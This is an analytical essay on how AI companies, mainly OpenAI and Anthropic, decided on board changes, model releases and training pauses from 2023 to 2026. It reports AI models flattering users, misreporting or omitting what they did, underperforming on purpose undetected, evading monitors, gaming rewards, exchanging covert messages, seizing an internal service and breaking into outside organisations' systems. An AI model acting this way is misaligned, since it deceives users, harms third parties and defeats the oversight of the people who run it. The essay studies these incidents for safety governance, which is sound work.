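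Over the weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever recalled that the talks were extremely brief and that Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday the board publicly stood by its decision and replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to join them. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever had signed by early Monday. Altman returned as chief executive on Tuesday, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*.

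When Sutskever changed sides, the three outside directors still held three of the four votes. They gave way even though they could have kept Altman out, so a change in the vote count can't explain the reversal. Bargaining power can explain it, because the staff could leave together and Microsoft could employ them. In a message, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included, which suggests that the people involved took the plan to move to Microsoft seriously.

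Sutskever testified that he withdrew his support for the removal because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. He recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever disagreed with Toner, at least in those circumstances. The four directors who agreed to dismiss Altman seem not to have settled how much damage they would accept to make the dismissal last. They discovered their disagreement only after they had acted, which makes this a good example of problematic preferences in the garbage-can model.

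Murati's conduct may still have made a difference. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the Wall Street Journal's account, the directors had counted on her support but didn't tell her their reasons when they asked her to take over. Toner complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, when "she was the wind". Murati's explanation was that the board had not followed a process people could trust, and that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". If she had backed the board, some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter. They would still have had Microsoft's offer, so her support might have slowed the reversal without preventing it.

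The directors made the vote possible by keeping their discussion secret from Altman, the staff and Microsoft, but this meant they faced the strongest opponents of their decision after announcing it, with no time to persuade them. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

A board that ordered a halt to training could meet the same kind of resistance, since a long halt might also threaten the value of employees' shares and an investor's plans. But the staff might support the halt. In 2023 they threatened to leave in defense of a popular chief executive, while in September 2026 researchers' concerns led OpenAI to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

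### The board afterwards

Only one of the four directors who had voted for removal, D'Angelo, stayed on the board (Fortune, 2024). Bret Taylor, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who all had experience running or advising large organizations, joined later. Altman also regained his seat, which brought the board to seven members.

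Bargaining over the new members continued. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and that his side vetoed at least two. He described this input as suggestions. Altman had already proposed Taylor during the earlier search, when, as McCauley recalled, Taylor mentioned that he had known Altman for a long time. A candidate from that deadlocked search thus became part of the settlement of a different dispute.

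Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The company also lost some of the staff who might have brought safety concerns to the board. In May 2024, shortly after Sutskever left, it disbanded the team he had helped to lead, which worked on the safety of future models. Later that year it disbanded Campbell's team, which studied the risks of more advanced AI. The joint safety board with Microsoft, whose reviews had featured in several of the complaints, had become "less slapdash" during Toner's time as a director, but she still considered it fragile at her deposition.

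## Release decisions at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 crisis was about who should run OpenAI. The company's later release decisions are closer to pause decisions, because each time somebody could have held back a model. Outsiders know enough about four of them to compare how much the evidence and the schedule mattered. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, an update to it in April 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it called off GPT-6.1 Astra later that month.

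### GPT-4o and a fixed launch date

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its then-new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a report republished by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and testers compressed the evaluations into a week despite complaints from employees. Before the testing began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party.

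A member of OpenAI's testing team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The newspaper didn't report that the tests found anything dangerous, and the employees who complained mostly expected the model to pass.

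The testing team had prepared for the rush. In April its representative met company leaders, including Mira Murati, and they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

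Under this plan, bad results could change which version OpenAI launched, but not when. That is sensible if the results are clearly good or clearly bad, but it works poorly if they are puzzling and need another two weeks of study. A short test is more likely to produce puzzling results. The advisers could object in principle, but they would have had to do so almost at once.

So the date affected the decision mainly by limiting the search for evidence, as a deadline can at a drug regulator. This may not have been an isolated case. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned that February, before these tests, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. After GPT-4o, the testing team's representative said the staff had agreed not to do it that way again, and Held promised more time in future.

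### The update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is fuller and unusually frank about how the launch decision went wrong, though no outsider seems to have checked it.

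The company had several kinds of evidence before the launch, and its rules treated them differently.

| Evidence | What it indicated | Role in the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good | Counted in favor |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Counted in favor |
| Safety tests, mostly for misuse by malicious users | No problem reported | Could block the launch |
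| Tests for deception and false statements | Not reported | Mostly tracked long-term progress |
| Research on emotional reliance | Still under way | Not yet part of the launch process |
| Impressions of expert testers | The model "felt" slightly off | Considered, then overruled |

Employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no launch test measured it. In the garbage-can model, this was a fault in the access structure, which determines which problems can affect which decisions. A test of whether GPT-4o would help a malicious user with a weapon could stop the launch, but its tendency to encourage an unhappy user's worst ideas was left to a research project. The launch was therefore partly a decision by oversight, meaning a choice made without attention to an existing problem.

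The access structure explains only part of the decision, because the testers' unease did reach the people who decided. OpenAI describes an explicit choice between withholding the update because of "subjective flags" and launching it because of good numbers. But the flags were weak, since the testers were mainly worried about tone and style and none of them named sycophancy as the problem. If the testers had included someone from the research on emotional reliance, that person might have named the problem and given a reason to take it seriously.

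The good numbers were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it suspects that this helped weaken the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the update by a trial that counted the same kind of ratings, on which a model that has learned to please users will tend to do well. Willison (2025), an independent developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over the testers.

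Nothing suggests that the launch date mattered much, since OpenAI would probably have launched the same update a week later under the same rules. The size of the launch may have mattered more. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, but later concluded that no launch is small.

Once the update was in use, staff watched the early reactions for two days and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, four days after the rollout had started. OpenAI then promised to consider blocking launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the only signs were indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. This allowed launch decisions to take into account the kind of evidence that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later.

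### GPT-6 Astra and two kinds of bad news

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the worrying results had come in over the previous few days and that the company had reached its conclusion the night before. If that is right, OpenAI did not wait for a scheduled review to consider the evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interpreted the post as announcing a delay of the release, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of both development and release.

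Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had built an attack that broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer.

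Crossing this threshold meant that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards, but it didn't have to cancel the model. OpenAI announced the Critical rating and said its safeguards were good enough in the same post. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 59%. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities, and automatic monitors could stop a task that seemed unauthorized.

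OpenAI had given no public launch date and still declined to offer one on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It began the release two days later. Without a public date, outsiders can't tell whether the safety work determined the timing or had to fit a schedule that only the company knew.

Astra had also become harder to monitor, a problem for which there was no threshold. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, in a "chain of thought" that other software can scan for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage,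 it sometimes evaded the company's monitors. The overview says that monitorability "has decreased"; the longer model card calls the decrease "substantial", in a passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI argued that these results came largely from tests in which staff had instructed the model to evade them, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. Some good evidence supports the second claim. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI built a test with very hard tasks and tempting but forbidden shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, pursued the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

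Even if a model gets a perfect score, making no attempts in *n* independent tests, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3% after 100 tests. Evaluation awareness would also make the result less reassuring, and it is more difficult to detect when the chain of thought is harder to read. OpenAI accepted much of this on 9 September, six days after the release. According to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it revised the card that day to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

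Some outside experts objected more to the precedent Astra set than to the model itself. Astra is a looped Transformer, which runs information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing as text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until humans could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. These experts had no part in the release decision, and the rollout had already begun when they raised their objections.

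The cyber result exceeded a threshold OpenAI had set in advance and led to delays, restrictions and new safeguards, while the loss of monitorability led to a public warning and more research. OpenAI's overview gives no minimum level of monitorability for releasing a model. In this respect, monitorability in 2026 resembled sycophancy before the 2025 rollback, except that this time OpenAI measured the problem and told the public about it.

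### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI gave up its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal, which notes that the Journal did not say which ones. The model was more deceptive, in that it did not always report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned task without asking, and sometimes turned to outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point, as quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves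 next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

The model did write better, and it was less likely to stop before finishing a job, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make a model push through obstacles and also stay within its permission. GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence, which would have been a selling point, may therefore have been closely related to the fault that stopped its release.

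Of the four cases, this is the strongest counterexample to an explanation based on timing. OpenAI had a product, a planned launch month and strong competition, but it gave up the launch because of test results. The news came a day before its annual developer conference, where a company would prefer to discuss upcoming products.

Some details weaken the case a little. The news did not break on the day of the decision, whose date OpenAI hasn't published, and the Journal's report influenced when the public heard. The launch was not planned for the day of the conference. OpenAI also had other new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It kept the underlying model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels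 GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, so canceling the launch did not waste most of the investment.

The order in which OpenAI finished its models may also have mattered. Reports describe GPT-6.1 Astra as worse than its predecessor, which had scored unusually well. If three successive models scored 60, 90 and 80 out of 100 on staying within their instructions, the third would fail a rule that no model may be worse than the last. If the company had finished them in the order 60, 80 and 90, all three would have passed. OpenAI hasn't said whether it compares each model with the last or requires a fixed score.

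The company has not published the scores either. The press reports quote Jain but don't identify who made the decision, so a determined executive could have stopped the model on weaker evidence than the public imagines. This decision fits the evidence account best of the four, but it is among the hardest to check.

Meta's delay of its Muse model is hard to interpret. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was implying at the time that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and a delay Meta chose for safety reasons was a convenient example for that argument.

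### Whether the summer's incidents explain the cancellation

A defender of the timing account could argue that the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra led to its cancellation only because safety was already on every agenda. The circumstances were unusual, since OpenAI's agents had reached other organizations' systems besides Hugging Face's, and the company had halted training of its strongest models the week before the cancellation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that a Senate subcommittee was to hold a hearing on rogue agents that week and that Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from the training halt, but that doesn't rule out a general change of mood.

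Safety staff were paying attention. The Hong Kong news service etnet (2026) describes a post by an OpenAI employee who works on agent safety. He called the past months "hell" for the safety teams and said he had missed his sister's wedding. The teams had greatly increased their efforts since Hugging Face, which would have made them more likely to find a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra.

The mood alone can't have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, though, because OpenAI launched three other models that September. OpenAI went ahead with GPT-6 Astra, which had better alignment results than its predecessor, but not with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose results were worse. This is close to the timing test's second comparison, in which only the evidence varies, but the match is imperfect because the training halt came between the last of the three launches and the news of the cancellation.

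A better reply is that the summer's incidents made room in release decisions only for problems that resembled them. GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its instructions and used outside tools without permission, much as the agents in July had. A fall in monitorability, which did not resemble a break-in, did not stop GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced new alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, according to its system card for GPT-6 Astra. The incidents may therefore have influenced the later decision through new rules as well as through people's attention.

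This version doesn't fit the other half of the complaint well, because deception had been a possible ground for blocking a launch since May 2025, more than a year before the break-in.

Another problem with the reply is that the incidents were evidence, not only a distraction or a source of pressure. Suppose a new model oversteps its instructions in 2% of long tasks and its predecessor did so in 1%. Managers who believe that one overstep in 10,000 leads to a serious break-in might accept the increase. If they conclude from the summer's incidents that the true figure is one in 100, the same test result implies a hundred times as much harm. A company that became stricter for this reason would be responding to what it had learned, even though the test result had not changed.

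The events of the summer probably made the cancellation more likely, partly because OpenAI learned something from them and partly because they made a careless release more embarrassing. The bad test results still seem to have been necessary.

### Comparable evidence at other launches

The reply would be stronger if similar evidence had not stopped a release in calmer times, but the public record contains no clear case from before the summer. Nobody reported a bad result for GPT-4o in 2024, and the warning about its 2025 update was an impression, not a measured decline. The 56% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would be alarming enough, but OpenAI built that test after the break-in, so the result doesn't show how the company weighed such evidence before the break-in.

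A closer comparison came after the cancellation, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", apparently on this problem.

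| Model | Bad news before the decision | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers felt that something was slightly off | Released, then rolled back |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | Released with restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, and worse at staying within its instructions | Canceled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles from its reports | Released |

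The last two rows look inconsistent, since both models had become less honest about their work. However, leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action, and GPT-6.2 Astra had not generally become worse at staying within its instructions. That does not much reassure Mowshowitz, who expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them. He therefore takes a similar score to mean that the company is losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra did show more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors.

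OpenAI may have been under more time pressure in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These events gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, but they are not evidence that anyone lowered a standard. The release came 17 to 47 days after the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, depending on the exact date planned, so the company had gone without a new flagship for only a few weeks. If OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the tests it later gave to GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders could see whether one standard explains both decisions.

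## Training and testing pauses in 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it, but a model can do harm long before its release. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of outside organizations, and both companies then halted some training and testing. The dates they have published show how long each danger existed before they stopped any work.

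The companies wrote most of this record themselves. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI gives many times to the minute and admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore omits the preceding weeks, when OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the work continue.

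### What stopped, and when

One early pause came after a model got around restrictions on its access, though it attacked no one. OpenAI had given some staff the model, which was built to work alone for long periods. In one case it published results it had been told to share only inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company halted internal use, built new tests from these failures and later restored limited access.

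In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, looking for material that would help them pass the test. Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests that a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. In September, an OpenAI research model used a different configuration error to gain limited internet access.

The dates in the table come mainly from the companies' own accounts, including the technical report, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

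| What stopped | What continued | Event | Company knew | Company decided | Work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Not stated | Before July | During monitored use | Not published | Several weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI: the cybersecurity test, then research runs in which models used tools | Customer products | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | From 19 July | Case by case |
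| OpenAI: the research model behind the breach | Other models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 23–25 July | Not by 26 August |
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models meant for release | Products and other research | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 4 August | By 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | July breach and Astra's test results | 20 July to 7 August | By 18 August | 28 August |
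| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development | Astra work that met new security rules | Early August | 6–7 August | 7 August | In stages |
| Anthropic: all cybersecurity tests | Training | January, April and later | 23–24 July; August for the January case | 23 July | By 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Other RL | As above, and a British government test | July and August | Not published | Mostly by 31 August |
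| OpenAI: RL and internal use of frontier models | AI agents' attacks on the new defenses | September | September | 20 September | 1 October |

OpenAI disclosed its two-week RL pause on 18 August. The pause seems to have ended by then, which would mean it began by 4 August, at most 15 days after the company connected its agents to Hugging Face.

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused higher-risk RL environments "for several weeks" and that most of this training had resumed. If "several" means at least three, the pause began by 10 August. It was therefore probably under way on 14 August, when, according to Axios, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new report. The two statements are compatible because the pause covered only some environments. But anyone following the news in mid-August would have thought that only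 OpenAI had halted training. In Fortune on 2 September, Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading company to reveal such a pause.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining in November isn't in the table because Amodei said that no incident had caused it.

### From event to halt

For each danger, the next table shows how long it took somebody at the company to recognize the event, and how long after that the company halted some of the work involved.

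| Danger | Event to recognition | Recognition to halt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use the internet without permission, 26 May | Little or none, for one team | 54 days |
| OpenAI agents take control of an internal software service, 26 June | 9 days | Same day, but tests resumed two days later |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 days | None, because the test had stopped the day before |
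| Astra shows possibly Critical cyber abilities, early August | A few days | About a day |
| Claude breaks into an organization's systems, April | About 3 months | None, because tests had stopped the day before |
| Claude breaks into an organization's systems, January | About 7 months | No separate halt announced |
| OpenAI research model gains internet access, September | Apparently short | Apparently short |

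Once senior people understood that something serious had happened, some work usually stopped within about a day. In two cases the company stopped testing before it confirmed a break-in at an outside organization. This is good evidence that companies pause because of danger, since a company waiting for a convenient date would be unlikely to have acted so fast.

Most of the delay came earlier, while the danger went unnoticed or the people who noticed it did not tell anyone who would act. Problem latency starts only once somebody recognizes a problem, so it describes only part of this delay. The 54 days after 26 May fit the term fairly well, because a team at OpenAI had seen the behavior. The April and January break-ins went unaddressed for longer, but nobody at Anthropic knew about them. A standing weekly meeting on model behavior might have shortened OpenAI's delay, but it would not have helped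 Anthropic, which needed somebody to read the transcripts.

The 54 days probably made the danger worse. According to OpenAI's narrative of the incident, the research model that later led the attack on Hugging Face was one of several that began training in May and June. During those months, agents in training had an unplanned way to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI closed it in early July, but agents running on the newly trained model soon found another. Training under those conditions may have taught the model to look for such openings, although the overlap in dates doesn't prove it. In the 1972 simulation, by contrast, a problem takes the same effort to solve however long it has waited.

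### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's technical report is unusually useful because it also records several occasions when people noticed a danger and carried on.

In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the work continued. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were exchanging messages through an internal service, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the service crashed under the agents' heavy use. While restoring it, staff discovered that agents had taken administrative control of it. Staff took the service offline and fixed the flaw, and tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were using the internet again.

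Another alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders traced it to the same kind of test and began shutting the test down at 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

The alerts of 27 June and 19 July come close to a natural version of the timing test. Both came from OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring and led responders to the same test, but the decisions were opposite. The evidence also differed. By 19 July OpenAI knew about the takeover of its internal service, and agents were in the middle of a deeper intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face had also announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI had no sign yet that this attack was related to its own alert, but the news may have made people readier to worry about a rogue agent.

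The advice on 27 June came from whoever was on call, a fairly pure example of fluid participation. A specialist in model behavior might have been more troubled by agents that were secretly cooperating. On-call responders look mainly for intruders and broken systems, so a cybersecurity test that produces odd network activity could seem to them to be working as intended. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that such behavior doesn't fit neatly into the usual safety or security categories. It promises, among other changes, to "clarify decision rights" over pausing or ending the activity concerned.

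The discovery on 5 July was partly luck, because the agents might not have crashed the service if they had used it less. Staff then dealt with a software flaw. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message exchange or its significance at the time. The restart on 7 July was therefore partly a decision by oversight, made while a serious problem was attached to no decision. Cohen and colleagues would have classified the restart as resolution, since staff solved the problem they were considering.

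### Why Anthropic checked its records in July

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests and began searching its own test records "in response to this incident". It identified three incidents the next day, contacted the affected organizations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organizations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

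The evidence of the April incident had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. If OpenAI had made its announcement in September, Anthropic would probably have continued testing through August. That delay would fit the timing account, which predicts that changing only the date of a rival's announcement would change the date of the halt.

But OpenAI's announcement was also evidence about Anthropic's models, because the two companies run similar tests on similar systems. Suppose that searching the records is worth the effort only if the chance of finding a break-in is above 5%. A company that put the chance at 1% before the announcement and 20% afterwards would be right to start searching only after the announcement. Anthropic's review can therefore depend on when the news arrived and still be a sensible response to it.

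Casar (2026), a member of Congress, was harsher, writing in a letter to Amodei that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". Anthropic's figures partly support him. It acknowledges that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts after the tests. The three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs it eventually searched. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. For an even chance, Anthropic would have needed to sample about 11%, or some 15,400 runs, and the reviewer would still have had to recognize the break-in.

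The July search also missed an incident from January because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. According to Anthropic's later alignment assessment, staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Work for an outsider had again led staff to look. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

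Casar's criticism doesn't apply to everything Anthropic monitors. In February the company threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after it saw signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, because faulty ones were appearing faster than staff could fix them. It then flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic took both steps months before the summer's disclosures, in response to problems its staff were already watching for.

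The break-ins happened where both companies watched less closely. Anthropic writes that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and internal use of its frontier models, which it thought carried the highest risk. Staff had removed some of the usual safeguards from safety tests to measure what the models could do, so these tests could be less safe than they looked.

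This influence is more systematic than chance. It resembles the access structure in the garbage-can model, because evidence from a training run had a regular route to people who could act on it, while evidence from a test often did not. A company can pause promptly whenever its monitors detect a problem and still miss a danger they don't cover.

### How one company's incident reached the next

Hugging Face found the attack first, without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI responded as an ordinary customer worried about its data, asking Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files their own agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack,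 and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI identified itself publicly the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI stopped the cybersecurity test on 19 July because of its own alert, not Hugging Face's disclosure. The disclosure helped OpenAI learn how far the damage had spread. On 20 July, the company blocked the test altogether and cut off much of its research environment's internet access. OpenAI's own evidence was probably enough to stop one test, but outside information contributed more to the wider halts.

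In its 30 July post, Anthropic encouraged other companies to search their records too. Within about a week, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had broken into another organization's system after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) doesn't explain why Meta looked. The order of events suggests that the earlier disclosures had some influence, but Meta might already have been investigating.

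These connections weaken the pauses as evidence that AI companies stop when they find danger. Seven of the nine rows in the table of pauses date from July and August, and at least five of those followed the same chain of discoveries, so the seven are closer to one episode than to seven independent ones. A fair test would need incidents that came to light separately, including some in months when nobody else was talking about rogue agents.

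The chain also depended on companies being willing to disclose embarrassing incidents, because Kingdon's "focusing events" draw attention to a problem only when people hear about them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave both a reason to keep incidents quiet. If OpenAI had repaired its systems and told only Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have searched its own records until months later.

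Some incidents came to light too late to influence the first halts, in July. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anything OpenAI learned in August could still have affected the restart of the largest RL run on 28 August or the September pause. When OpenAI announced the restart in "Path to Astra", it attributed the decision to new safety and security requirements and did not mention newly discovered incidents.

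### Choosing what to stop

A company that pauses work must also decide how much of it to pause. OpenAI kept its products running and continued smaller RL runs but held back its largest one. When it moved research into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment work. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests but only the higher-risk training environments. Both companies write "we paused", which doesn't identify who made the decision.

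Differences in the evidence explain some of the difference in scope. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, whereas Claude had used an internet connection that somebody had left open. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy also required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay. The halt to parts of the Astra work fits the evidence account better than the other pauses do, because it followed a written rule and the company's own test results, and Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

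The diagnosis of an incident can also determine the scope of a pause. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. On that view, repairing the test environments would be enough. Anthropic later concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way, tending to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been recklessly willing to do harm for the sake of a task. Those faults might come from training, so they are a reason to pause training as well. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. Disclosing them quickly helped the affected organizations, but the haste affected how Anthropic interpreted the evidence.

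Executives had more discretion over when to restart. Casar asked whether Anthropic would delay comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished an independent review. By the time he wrote, Anthropic had resumed most of the RL it had paused. Two days before his letter, it had described its work with METR as still being planned. Its new monitors and stricter environments may have justified the restart, but no outsider had yet finished checking them.

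The authority account doesn't require that executives acted cynically. The amount OpenAI spent on the changes suggests that it took the danger seriously, since a company that wanted only good publicity could have found something cheaper. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of the model use being monitored. Fortune (2026) reports experts' estimates that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

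OpenAI has since given its staff some of the authority to stop work. Under a rule it announced on 18 August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Work now stops if nobody reaches a decision, which reverses the default on 27 June. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the test would have stopped by 12:33 UTC, about five hours earlier than it did. During those hours, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems.

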